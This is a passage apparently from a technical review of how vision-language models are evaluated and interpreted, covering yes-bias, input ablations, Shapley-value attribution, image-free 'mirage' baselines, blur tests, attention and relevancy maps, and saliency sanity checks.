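The bias towards "match" reappears in generative models as a bias towards "yes". *Verb Mirage* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used HICO, a collection of photographs with labelled actions. It asked models about actions that fit the object, such as "Is someone washing a cup?" for a picture of somebody holding one. LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" for 97% of the verbs listed in the labels. Its published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it answered "no" for only about 29% of the unlisted verbs. These figures are close to the 93.8% and 27.8% that Hendricks and Nematzadeh measured for a fusion encoder three years earlier. Qwen2-VL-7B correctly answered "no" for about 66% of the unlisted verbs.

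LLaVA-1.5 chose the right verb from four options 57% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. It therefore has information about verbs that mostly doesn't show in its yes-or-no answers. Its score fell to 51% when the options left out the object, so it also relies on the object to identify the action.

The yes-bias affects other tests too. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 95% of prompts based on Winoground, although the right answer was "no" for half of them. The model answered 53% of the individual prompts correctly, but got both prompts in a pair right only 7% of the time. *VaPR* (2025) finds the same bias in versions of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. Its training method made models say "no" more often than "yes", which the paper attributes to better perception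 and reasoning. As the COCO-trained model showed, a shift towards "no" isn't by itself evidence of such an improvement.

Strong biases towards one answer persist in 2026 models, at least on a task that doesn't involve verbs. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the best models separate real from generated portraits better than young adults do, with a $d'$ of up to 3.4. Yet Claude Opus 4.8 called 86.9% of all portraits AI-generated, while Llama 4 Maverick leaned heavily towards calling them real.

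Incomplete labels can make a model seem to get more verbs wrong than it does. HICO-DET is a version of HICO that also marks where people and objects are. Lei, Wang and Tan (2025) criticise it in *CrossHOI-Bench* for leaving out many valid actions. For instance, a photograph of a person on aircraft steps may fit both "boarding" and "exiting", but the labels list only one. Some of the "yes" answers that *Verb Mirage* counts as wrong may therefore be right.

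Lei and colleagues checked every question by hand and allowed more than one of the four options to be correct. In this format, the models select too few verbs instead of too many. For example, if somebody is jumping while holding a surfboard, a model may select only "jumping". When the question marked the person it was about, 79.9% of the verbs Qwen3-VL-30B selected were correct, but it selected only 54.2% of the correct verbs.

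The same test also found errors that a bias towards "yes" doesn't explain. In five models from the Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL families, between 21% and 25% of the wrong answers were actions that somebody else in the picture was performing. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, for instance, recognised an action in the scene but linked it to the wrong person when it selected "throwing" for a player who was blocking the ball.

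## Removing parts of the input

Guided masking gives evidence about the picture's role only if researchers also repeat the test with the picture hidden and compare the results. This comparison is an input ablation. If removing part of the input leaves the output unchanged, the output did not depend on that part, at least while the rest was available. If the output changes, it may have depended on the missing part, or the damaged input may have disrupted the model in some other way.

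### Hiding the image and hiding the caption

Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, ran ablations in both directions on five fusion encoders, including LXMERT, ViLBERT and UNITER. They used captioned photographs for which annotators had linked phrases in the captions to boxes around the objects, such as "girl" to the box around a tennis player.

In the first test, the model predicts the hidden words of a phrase. It receives the rest of the caption along with the whole image, the image without the matching object, or no image. In the second test, the model predicts what kind of object a hidden region shows. It receives the rest of the image along with the whole caption, the caption without the matching phrase, or no caption.

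Frank and colleagues measured the loss rather than accuracy. For words, this is the masked-word loss from training, in bits, so each additional bit means the model assigns half the probability to the right words. For regions, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for 1,601 object classes are from those of the object detector that supplied the regions.

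Removing the whole image made word prediction up to 25% worse. Removing the whole caption raised the loss for predicting image regions by only 1% to 10%, and removing just the phrase that matched the region raised it by 0.5% to 3%. The models used images to predict words, but they barely used words to predict what a region shows.

Frank and colleagues looked for the cause by changing the training loss, starting from random weights instead of BERT's, training on images first, and varying how strictly they hid overlapping regions. None of these changes removed the asymmetry. The researchers suspect it came from the labels that the detector supplied during training. In 10,159 cases where the two could be compared, the detector's first choice matched the noun in the caption only 38% of the time, so captions were a poor guide to the labels. When the test took the nouns in the caption as the right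 answers instead, the models still made almost no use of the caption. That fits a habit learned from noisy labels and suggests that the asymmetry reflects what the training rewarded rather than a limit of the architecture.

The study also included a text-only control, a BERT model trained further on the same kind of captions. The fusion encoders predicted words better than this control when they had the image, but worse when they did not. A fusion encoder's performance without the image therefore underestimates how well words can be predicted from text alone, so the drop in performance when the image is removed overestimates what the image adds.

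### Averaging over many ablations

In *MM-SHAP*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) object to ablations that rely on accuracy. Such studies define the importance of the image as

$$V = \text{Acc}(\text{image}, \text{text}) - \text{Acc}(\text{text})$$

If a model misreads a picture and is wrong both with and without it, $V$ is zero for that item even though the model used the picture. In matching tests, $V$ can also be zero when the model is right, because a model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a photograph of a dog will probably also reject it for a blank image. The same effect helped raise ViLBERT's accuracy on SVO-Probes when Beňová and colleagues hid the image. Misread pictures are a less serious problem for Frank and colleagues' study, which measures loss, because loss can change even when the model's top prediction stays wrong.

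MM-SHAP instead measures changes in the model's output, whether the output is right or wrong. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. The players here are the $n$ text tokens and image patches. The winnings are the output $val(S)$, such as the match probability, when the model receives only the tokens in the set $S$. The Shapley value of token $j$ is

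$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[val(S \cup \{j\}) - val(S)\big]$$

This is equivalent to revealing the tokens one at a time, noting how much the output changes when token $j$ appears, and averaging over every possible order. (The formula printed in the paper omits a factor of $1/n$, which cancels out in the final score.)

Suppose the input is the one-word caption "dog" and an image with a single patch. The match probability is 0.1 with both hidden, 0.3 with only the word visible, 0.2 with only the patch visible and 0.9 with both visible. The word adds 0.2 if it is revealed first and 0.7 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The patch adds 0.1 if first and 0.6 if second, so its value is 0.35. The two values sum to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Removing each token on its own from the complete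 input would give the word 0.7 and the patch 0.6, which counts their joint effect twice.

MM-SHAP adds up the absolute values for all text tokens, $\Phi_T$, and for all image patches, $\Phi_I$. The text's share is

$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T + \Phi_I}$$

and the image has the remainder. In the example, the text's share is 56% and the image's 44%.

The exact calculation is impractical for real inputs. A caption of 16 tokens and an image of 16 patches together have about 4.3 billion subsets. MM-SHAP samples only $2n+1$ of them, where $n$ is the total number of tokens and patches, or 65 in this case. The result for a single picture is therefore rough, though averages over a dataset are steadier.

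Parcalabescu and Frank applied the method to six models. CLIP relied on image and text about equally, LXMERT relied more on the image, and versions of ALBEF relied more on the text. Earlier studies had disagreed about which input matters more, and these results suggest that the answer varies by model. Differences between tasks may also explain part of the disagreement. Frank and colleagues measured how much one input helps to predict the other, rather than how much each contributes to a match score.

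An even split does not show that a model compares the picture with the caption. These three invented models have very different match probabilities, but all of them have Shapley values of 0.4 for the text and 0.4 for the image:

| Model | Both hidden | Text only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either input is enough | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Each input adds separately | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
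| Only the combination counts | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Matching a caption to a picture requires something like the third model. MM-SHAP can't distinguish that model from the other two, but the underlying probabilities can.

*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) extended the method to generative models. These models produce several tokens, each with its own set of Shapley values. The extension divides each set by the sum of its absolute values, so that every output token counts equally, and then averages the sets. In four 7-billion-parameter models, text contributed more than the image on every task. The image's share was larger when the models explained their answers than when they gave the answers, and larger still when they reasoned before answering.

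Some of the text's share may come from the instructions in the prompt. Hiding the words that tell the model to answer "A" or "B" could greatly change the probability of "A" without affecting how the model uses the picture. The shares also don't show how large the total effect was. On VALSE, one of the four models, BakLLaVA, rejected practically every image-caption pair, so its shares for that task are based on changes in probability that almost never led to a different answer.

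### Current models without the image

For models available only through a company's interface, the simplest ablation is to leave out the image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, did this in March 2026 with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on six benchmarks of questions about images and videos. The prompts still referred to an image and did not mention that it was missing. They define a mirage score as

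$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the image}}{\text{accuracy with the image}}$$

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

This ratio needs a correction for chance. Suppose a model scores 60% with the image and 45% without it on questions with four options. The ratio is 45/60, or 75%. But a model that guesses at random scores 25%, so even a model that learned nothing from the text would keep 25/60, or 42%, of its accuracy. Subtracting chance from both figures gives

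$$\frac{45-25}{60-25} = \frac{20}{35} \approx 57\%$$

The problem is worse for yes-or-no questions. If a model has 60% accuracy with the image, random guessing without it would give a ratio of 83%. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has only yes-or-no questions.

Asadi and colleagues also report how many questions each of three models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks. These counts allow the same correction with real data, here for two of the models:

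| Benchmark (chance) | Model | With images | Without images | Ratio | Ratio corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (25%) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro (25%) | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (20%) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (20%) | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA (20%) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
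| MicroVQA (20%) | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

All of these scores without images are well above chance, so the text alone reveals a good deal about the answers. But the images contribute much more than the headline figure suggests, especially for Gemini 3 Pro. The paper states that every model's accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding images. Its counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. On MedXpertQA-MM, the model scores 37.9% without images and gains 39.9 points with them.

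The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and that it should guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in 5 and the same in 2. They suggest that a model that proceeds as if it had an image uses patterns in the benchmark that it does not use when it knowingly guesses. This remains a hypothesis because they did not examine the model's internal states. Whatever the cause, a blind baseline measured only by asking a model to guess may be too low.

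A model's description of an image isn't evidence that the model used an image. In another experiment with no images, the models described visual details more than 60% of the time on average without expressing any doubt. For instance, when asked for a license plate number, Gemini 3 Pro gave one and said the plate was from Texas.

Accuracy without images is far lower when the questions contain fewer clues and models must write their own answers. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 images from existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. For the hardest version, Gemini received only the image, so it could not carry over clues from the original question. Without images, six open models scored between 1% and 9% across the original and new questions. Removing the images lowered the accuracy of one of them,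 Qwen3.5-9B, from 69.3% to 8.7% on the original questions and from 42.0% to 3.9% on the hardest version.

These results are compatible with the mirage scores. Free-form answers are hard to guess, and a reply that no image was provided would count as wrong. Singla and colleagues also did not test how the closed models would do on the same questions without images.

### Removing detail a little at a time

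Removing the whole image shows whether the image matters, but not which parts of it matter or how much detail a model needs. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, investigated this with POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. Dropping 75% of the image tokens at random, just before they reached the language model, lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and a small Qwen3-VL model by only about 3%. Damaging the image itself did more harm:

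| Model | Full image | 75% of the image black | 75% noise mixed in | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94% | 76% | 72% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 81% | 60% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94% | 80% | 54% | 57% |

The models used the images, because without them most fell to the 50% expected from guessing. Dropping tokens had only a small effect, probably because the vision encoder had already mixed information between patches, so the remaining tokens may still describe parts of the picture whose own tokens are gone. Lan and colleagues mention this explanation in a footnote. Blacking out the image happens before any mixing, and it lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score by 18 points.

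Lan and colleagues also tested pictures that contained the object named in the question, hiding only that object. Blacking out the object's pixels lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's rate of "yes" answers from 96% to 90%. The shape of the black patch can still reveal the object, and blacking out the whole box around it lowered the rate to 74%. The rest of the scene may account for many of the remaining "yes" answers. Hiding the object also reduced the models' preference for "yes", measured as $\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$, even in many cases where the answer stayed the same, which shows a dependence on the object that accuracy does not measure.

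Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred the images of twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects disappeared. They tested two Qwen2.5-VL models and a version of LLaVA. If $A_1$ is the answer for the clear image and $A_j$ the answer at level $j$, an answer counts as stable through level $i$ only if

$$C_i = \prod_{j=1}^{i} \mathbb{1}[A_j = A_1] = 1$$

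which means that it never changed along the way. The rule excludes answers that changed and later returned to the original by chance. If a model guessed independently on a yes-or-no question, it would match its first answer on one blurred image half of the time, but on all seven only once in 128 times.

| Model | Same answer at the strongest blur | Same answer at every level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 49.2% | 32.2% |
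| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2% | 28.7% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 57.6% | 48.1% |

On RePOPE, a version of POPE with corrected labels, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but 93.3% of the stable answers were correct. Zhou and colleagues conclude that benchmarks give credit for many answers that do not change when the detail is removed.

A different explanation fits the RePOPE figures about as well. Suppose the correct answer to half of the questions is "no", and a model is right about 93% of the time on clear images but says "no" whenever it can't make out the object. Its original "no" answers then stay the same at every level of blur. About half of all answers are stable, about 93% of those are correct, and overall accuracy falls to roughly 50%. But the model used every clear image, because it would have said "yes" if the object had been there. Separate figures for stable "yes" and "no" answers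 would show whether this happened, but Zhou and colleagues do not report them.

### How ablations mislead

**Unfamiliar inputs.** A model trained on ordinary photographs may respond to a black rectangle or random noise in ways that have little to do with the missing information. Across Zhou and colleagues' twelve benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 34.1% with the most blurred images, lower than the 37.8% it scored with no image. Frank and colleagues tried to avoid unfamiliar inputs by replacing each removed region with the dataset's average feature vector, which carries no information about the particular picture but stays within the usual range of values. However, an average may still be unlike any real region. Using several kinds of removal is a useful check, since black patches, blur and a missing image are unfamiliar in different ways.

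**Redundant evidence.** If a picture shows two dogs, hiding either one alone will not change the answer to "Is there a dog?", so each test suggests that the model does not use the hidden dog. Shapley values handle this case because they also include cases where the other dog is already hidden. For the first model in the table of invented models, removing one input changes nothing, but each input still has a Shapley value of 0.4. A simpler remedy is to remove all possible evidence for the answer at once.

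**Leakage from overlapping regions.** Object detectors often return overlapping boxes, so a hidden object may remain visible in a larger box. The usual measure of overlap, intersection over union, divides the area two boxes share by the total area they cover. For a 10 × 10 box inside a 50 × 50 box, this is 100/2,500, or 4%. That is well below the 40% threshold used in training the encoders, so the larger box would stay in the input even though it contains the whole object. Frank and colleagues therefore divided the shared area by the area of the target box, which gives 100% here, and removed every box above 50%. Lowering this threshold made word prediction worse, so the remaining boxes had still provided some information about the hidden objects.

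An experimenter may hide something other than the intended object. Lan and colleagues used one model to extract the object's name from the question, another to find it in the picture and a third to outline it. If any of these is wrong, the object stays visible and the tested model's correct "yes" looks like a failure to use the image. Human-drawn boxes, like those in Frank and colleagues' data, reduce this risk, as would replacing the object and then checking the new picture by eye.

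**Accidental agreement.** An answer can stay the same by luck, particularly when there are only two options. Zhou and colleagues require agreement at every level, which removes most random coincidences but not those caused by a default answer. Comparing probabilities instead of final answers helps with both, as does making sure that the correct answer differs from the one the model gives when it can't see the image.

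### Unneeded images and unused images

When a model answers an item correctly without the image, the item does not require the image, but the model may still use the image when it has one. Similarly, a person who can guess that the grass in a photograph is green may still look at the photograph, and would notice if the grass were blue. Asadi and colleagues likewise state that they do not claim models never use images.

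Their clearest evidence about benchmark items comes from a small text-only model they trained on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, much as the Test-set Stress-Test trains one on a benchmark's own items. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, the model outscored both the leading multimodal models and radiologists, who had the X-rays. The result shows how well the questions can be answered without the X-rays, but not whether the multimodal models used the X-rays.

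Asadi and colleagues also tried to clean three benchmarks by removing every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed 77% of MicroVQA, although lucky guesses probably account for much of that. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%, of the questions. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. Such a low score is possible because the procedure keeps only questions that all three models had answered wrongly without the image, so any of them that repeated its text-based answers would score zero.

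Questions of this kind can test whether a model uses the image. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, used sentences with a missing word, such as "Some women are playing ___ on the beach". From the text alone, a model may predict "volleyball", but in the picture the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball. If the model switches to "soccer" when given the picture, it has used the picture. If it keeps "volleyball", seeing the picture did not correct its mistake.

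Fang and colleagues then asked the models simpler questions about the same pictures. In cases where Gemma 3 4B had kept its wrong word, it still correctly answered 92.9% of questions like "Is soccer being played in the image?" but only 16.1% of questions like "Are the women playing volleyball?" This could mean that the model recognised the soccer game but did not use it to complete the sentence. However, the right answer was always "yes" to the first kind and "no" to the second, so a bias towards "yes" would produce the same pattern.

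Lan and colleagues ran a more direct test by using an image editor to replace the object in the question with an unrelated one. This changed the correct answer from "yes" to "no", but six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. Some of these errors may come from imperfect edits. However, the models answered "no" far more often than they did on the original pictures, so their answers depended on the object at least part of the time.

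## Visualising attention and activations

Ablation tests only the parts of the input that a researcher thinks to remove. Visualisation methods use the model's internal values to mark the words and image regions behind an output, so they can point to parts nobody had thought to test. The pictures are easy to read, but they can look convincing even when they are inaccurate.

### Reading attention weights

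The simplest method is to look at the attention weights. Each transformer layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own weights. VisualBERT and the base version of UNITER both have 12 layers with 12 heads each, so one image-caption pair produces 144 tables of weights.

Cao, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Behind the Scene*, used these weights to ask whether UNITER relies more on text or on images. For each head $j$, they added up the attention that the summary token, which supplies the match score, gives to the words, and did the same for the image regions:

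$$I_{M,j} = \sum_{i \in M} \alpha_{ij}$$

Here $M$ is the set of text tokens or image tokens, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight on token $i$. On average, text received more attention than images, especially in the middle layers, and Cao and colleagues concluded that predictions depend more on text. They state this for pretrained models in general but measured only UNITER, because LXMERT's summary token cannot attend to words and regions at the same time.

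A high weight on a word's position does not necessarily mean the model relies on text, because the vector at that position may already contain information from the picture. Cao and colleagues showed such mixing in another experiment, where they sorted each layer's hidden states into two clusters and compared these with the real division into words and regions. On captioned photographs, agreement (1 is a perfect match) fell from 0.36 in UNITER's first layer to 0.20 in its last. Most of the fall came in the last four layers, so mixing can't fully explain why text gets a larger share of attention in the middle ones. But Parcalabescu and Frank, who used Shapley values to measure effects on the output, found that text did not generally dominate across models.

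*What Does BERT with Vision Look At?* (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2020) tested whether individual heads in VisualBERT link words to the right regions, using the same photographs with linked phrases and boxes as Frank and colleagues. For each phrase and head, the region that received the most attention counted as correct if its intersection over union with the annotated box was at least 50%. The best head was right 50.77% of the time, compared with 17.33% for always choosing the object detector's highest-confidence region. Some heads also linked verbs to the people and things involved. The best head for verbs' subjects found the right region 44.64% of the time, against a baseline of 23.19%.

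Nobody had given VisualBERT these links during training, so the result is good evidence that the model encodes them, but weaker evidence that the model uses them. The accuracy figures for phrases ignore attention to other words, so a head that gives only 10% of its attention to the image can still count as accurate. Li and colleagues also did not switch off the accurate heads to see whether the model's output changed.

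The best head is wrong about half of the time, but the paper's three closing examples all show attention that matches the annotations. A longer version of the paper, *VisualBERT* (2019), is more balanced, showing three random examples that match and three that don't.

### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, questioned whether attention weights explain predictions. They mainly tested text-only models in which a recurrent network reads the words in both directions before a single attention layer combines them. If the weights show which words matter, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the predictions.

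Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently agree with gradients, which measure how much a small change to a word would change the output. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement. Changing the attention weights also did not consistently change the output. For one negative review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction, and shuffling that review's weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

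This is possible because attention produces a weighted sum, $\sum_j \alpha_j y_j$. If two vectors $y_1$ and $y_2$ are nearly the same, moving weight from one to the other has almost no effect on the sum. A recurrent network makes similar vectors more likely because it spreads information about each word to its neighbours. In a simpler model, where each vector contained information about only one word, the correlation rose to about 0.65.

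Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject the argument from alternative weights. A model computes its attention with parameters it learned together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace set the alternative weights separately for each text, so they did not show that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

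Their experiments support part of this reply. When they made all attention weights equal, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news task. A task that hardly needs attention is a poor place to test whether attention explains anything. They then used attention weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word separately:

| Source of the weights | F1 on film reviews |
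|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 |
| Weights the simpler network learned itself | 0.888 |
| Weights from the original model | 0.905 |
| Weights from a model trained to attend differently but predict the same | 0.700 |

Across a dataset, the original weights therefore contain useful information about which words matter, but they do not show that the most attended word caused a particular prediction.

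### Tokens that draw attention without relevant content

Because attention weights add up to one, a head must distribute all its weight even when no token is relevant. Language models often put this weight on the first text token, which researchers call an attention sink. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found similar sinks among the image tokens of multimodal models. These tokens receive high attention even though they are unrelated to the word being processed. Their hidden states have extremely large values in the same few dimensions as the first text token's.

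A sink can receive a lot of attention and still contribute little. The layer computes a value vector from each token's hidden state and multiplies it by the token's attention weight. *VisiPruner* (2025) found that visual sinks have unusually small value vectors. For example, a token with a weight of 0.4 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.04, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 1 contributes a vector of length 0.1. An attention map would make the first token look four times as important as the second.

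In one example, *VisiPruner* removed visual sinks with a combined attention weight of 0.053. The weight on sinks in the text prompt then rose by 0.051, so nearly all of the attention moved to other sinks rather than to relevant parts of the image. Some vision encoders include extra blank tokens, called registers, that can absorb such attention so that less of it falls on image patches.

### From attention to a relevancy map

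Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combine attention from all layers with gradients. The user first chooses an output $y$ to explain, such as LXMERT's score for "no match". The method multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how much $y$ would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads:

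$$\bar A = \operatorname{mean}_{h}\left[\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A} \odot A\right)^{+}\right]$$

Suppose one head has a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 2, and another has a weight of 0.6 with a gradient of −1. The products are 1.0 and −0.6. Setting the negative product to zero and averaging gives 0.5. Gradients also reduce the problem of sinks, because changing the weight on a very small value vector has little effect on $y$.

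A table $R$ records how relevant each token is to every other token. It starts as the identity matrix, with each token relevant only to itself, and each layer updates it:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

Take three tokens in this order: the summary token, the word "lies" and the image region showing a woman. Suppose that $\bar A$ links the word to the region with a value of 0.4 in the first layer. In the second layer, it links the summary token to the word with 0.5 and to the region with 0.1. The table then changes as follows:

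$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0.4\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.3\\0&1&0.4\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The top row gives the relevancy map for the output, with 0.5 for "lies" and 0.3 for the woman. Of the woman's 0.3, 0.1 reached the summary token directly and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 reached it through "lies". The last layer's attention alone would not include the 0.2.

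LXMERT processes words and regions in separate streams, so the method keeps separate tables for text and image. When words attend to regions, the table linking text to image changes by

$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar R^{tt})^{\top} \bar A\, \bar R^{ii}$$

where $\bar R^{tt}$ and $\bar R^{ii}$ are the tables within each stream, rescaled so that a token's relevance to itself counts as much as the relevance of all tokens it has drawn on.

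Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on 10,000 questions about images. When they removed the least relevant image tokens first, LXMERT kept most of its accuracy even with more than 80% of the tokens gone. Accuracy fell steeply when they removed the most relevant tokens first. The maps therefore rank regions well on average for question answering, but any single map, or a map for a matching test, could be wrong.

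### Two maps for two rejected captions

Beňová and colleagues used this method on two pairs from SVO-Probes in which the caption has a false verb. LXMERT correctly rejected both.

| Caption | Probability of a mismatch | Most relevant words | Most relevant regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A woman lies on a beach." | 97.83% | "lies" | The woman |
| "The person ran on the trail." | 98.72% | "person" and "trail" | The person, and partly the trail |

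They suggest that LXMERT compared "lies" with the picture of the beach, but in the other case relied on "person" and "trail" rather than the false verb. Both interpretations are plausible, but the maps alone can't confirm them.

The beach map is evidence that "lies" raised the mismatch score. This could be because LXMERT detected that the woman was not lying down, or because "lies" raises the score with any picture. Giving LXMERT the same caption with a picture of a woman lying on a beach would help distinguish these explanations.

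The trail map is only weak evidence that LXMERT ignored "ran", because information about the verb can move to the position of "person" in an early layer, and the update rule tracks such mixing only approximately. A more direct test would change "ran" to "walked" and nothing else. If LXMERT then accepted the caption, the verb must have mattered, even though the map gives it little relevance. If LXMERT still rejected the caption, the cause would probably be something else, such as a poor fit between "trail" and the picture.

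The image maps help even less, because a model has to use the region showing the person both to detect that someone is there and to recognise what that person is doing.

These correct rejections are also unusual. LXMERT rejected only 18.8% of the pairs with a false verb in Beňová and colleagues' matching test, and the two maps do not explain its errors on the rest. LXMERT's above-chance accuracy under equal weighting covers the whole dataset, so it is better evidence than either map that the picture affects the model's answers.

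Beňová and colleagues note that checking maps by hand is not feasible for more than 10,000 images, and present this as a limitation of matching tests. Researchers could automatically count how often the false verb has the highest relevance, much as Li and colleagues counted correct regions. They would also need the same count for true captions, because the maps might often highlight verbs even when the caption is true.

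### Activation maps for CLIP

CLIP's image encoder never receives the caption, so CLIP has no attention between words and image regions to visualise. Class-activation maps instead use the outputs of a late layer in the image encoder. In one CLIP model, this layer has 3,072 channels, each a 12 × 12 grid showing where in the picture the channel responds. The map is a weighted sum of these grids.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *gScoreCAM*, choose the weights in five steps:

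1. Run CLIP on the picture and a text, and record the channels.
2. Compute the gradients for each channel and keep the 300 channels with the largest averages.
3. Enlarge each of these channels to the size of the picture and use it as a mask, which darkens the areas where the channel is weak.
4. Compute CLIP's match score for each masked picture and the text.
5. Turn the scores into weights that add up to one, and add up the weighted channels.

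For picture $x$ and text $P$, the map is

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{300} w_i A_i, \qquad w = \operatorname{softmax}\big(s(P,\, x \odot A_i^{\text{up}})\big)$$

where $A_i$ is a channel, $A_i^{\text{up}}$ is its enlarged version and $s$ is the match score. The weights come from a form of input ablation, since each mask removes part of the picture.

Chen and colleagues evaluated the maps by turning them into boxes and comparing these with the labelled boxes around the named objects. On COCO, gScoreCAM found the right box 20.83% of the time, compared with 11.59% for Grad-CAM, an older method that weights channels by their gradients alone. On ImageNet-v2, where most pictures show one central object, gScoreCAM scored 56.61%. Always highlighting the centre scores 52.5%, so much of gScoreCAM's success there may come from the objects' central position.

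These scores depend on both the map and the model. If CLIP recognises boats partly by the water around them, an accurate map should highlight the water, but would get a low score. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) found that CLIP's maps, made with several methods and two types of image encoder, often highlight the background instead of the named object. Comparing the maps with object boxes can't show whether CLIP uses the background or the maps are wrong.

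Changing the text while keeping the picture the same is more informative. Chen and colleagues used a picture of an apple with a paper label reading "iPod", which CLIP classified as an iPod with a probability of 99.7%. The maps for "Granny Smith" and "iPod" highlighted different parts of the picture. Chen and colleagues conclude that CLIP distinguished the apple from the paper label, and that the error came from allowing only one answer for a picture with several objects.

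Researchers still use activation maps to study harder questions. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) applies Grad-CAM to CLIP to examine binding, but highlighted regions are limited evidence of binding. In a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, both objects are relevant to "red cube and blue sphere" and to "blue cube and red sphere", so the two maps could look the same even if CLIP distinguishes the captions.

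### Maps that survive random weights

A map that depends on what a model has learned should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers by randomising one layer after another, starting from the output. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same, so they could not explain what the classifiers had learned.

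In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers on shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but could not learn any real relationship between images and labels. Some methods still produced maps that clearly showed the objects.

Looking at a map is not enough to tell whether it depends on what the model has learned. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of a model's layers, the outline of a bird remained visible in the map produced by integrated gradients. An edge detector, which has no learned weights, also produced maps similar to those of some explanation methods.

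The choice of test images also affects the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. A method that fails on one dataset may therefore still be useful on another, and passing the test does not prove that a method's maps are accurate.

The same check would help interpret LXMERT's beach map. If the map still highlighted "lies" after LXMERT's weights were randomised, the highlighting could not come from anything the model had learned about the verb.

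### Attention and causal effects in generative models

Recent studies of generative models compare attention with the effects of changing the input or the model's internal computations. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sharply focused attention is a sign of a correct answer in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. Across 3,090 examples, the correlation between attention sharpness and correctness was 0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.034 to 0.036. But masking the 30% of image patches that ranked highest lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points.

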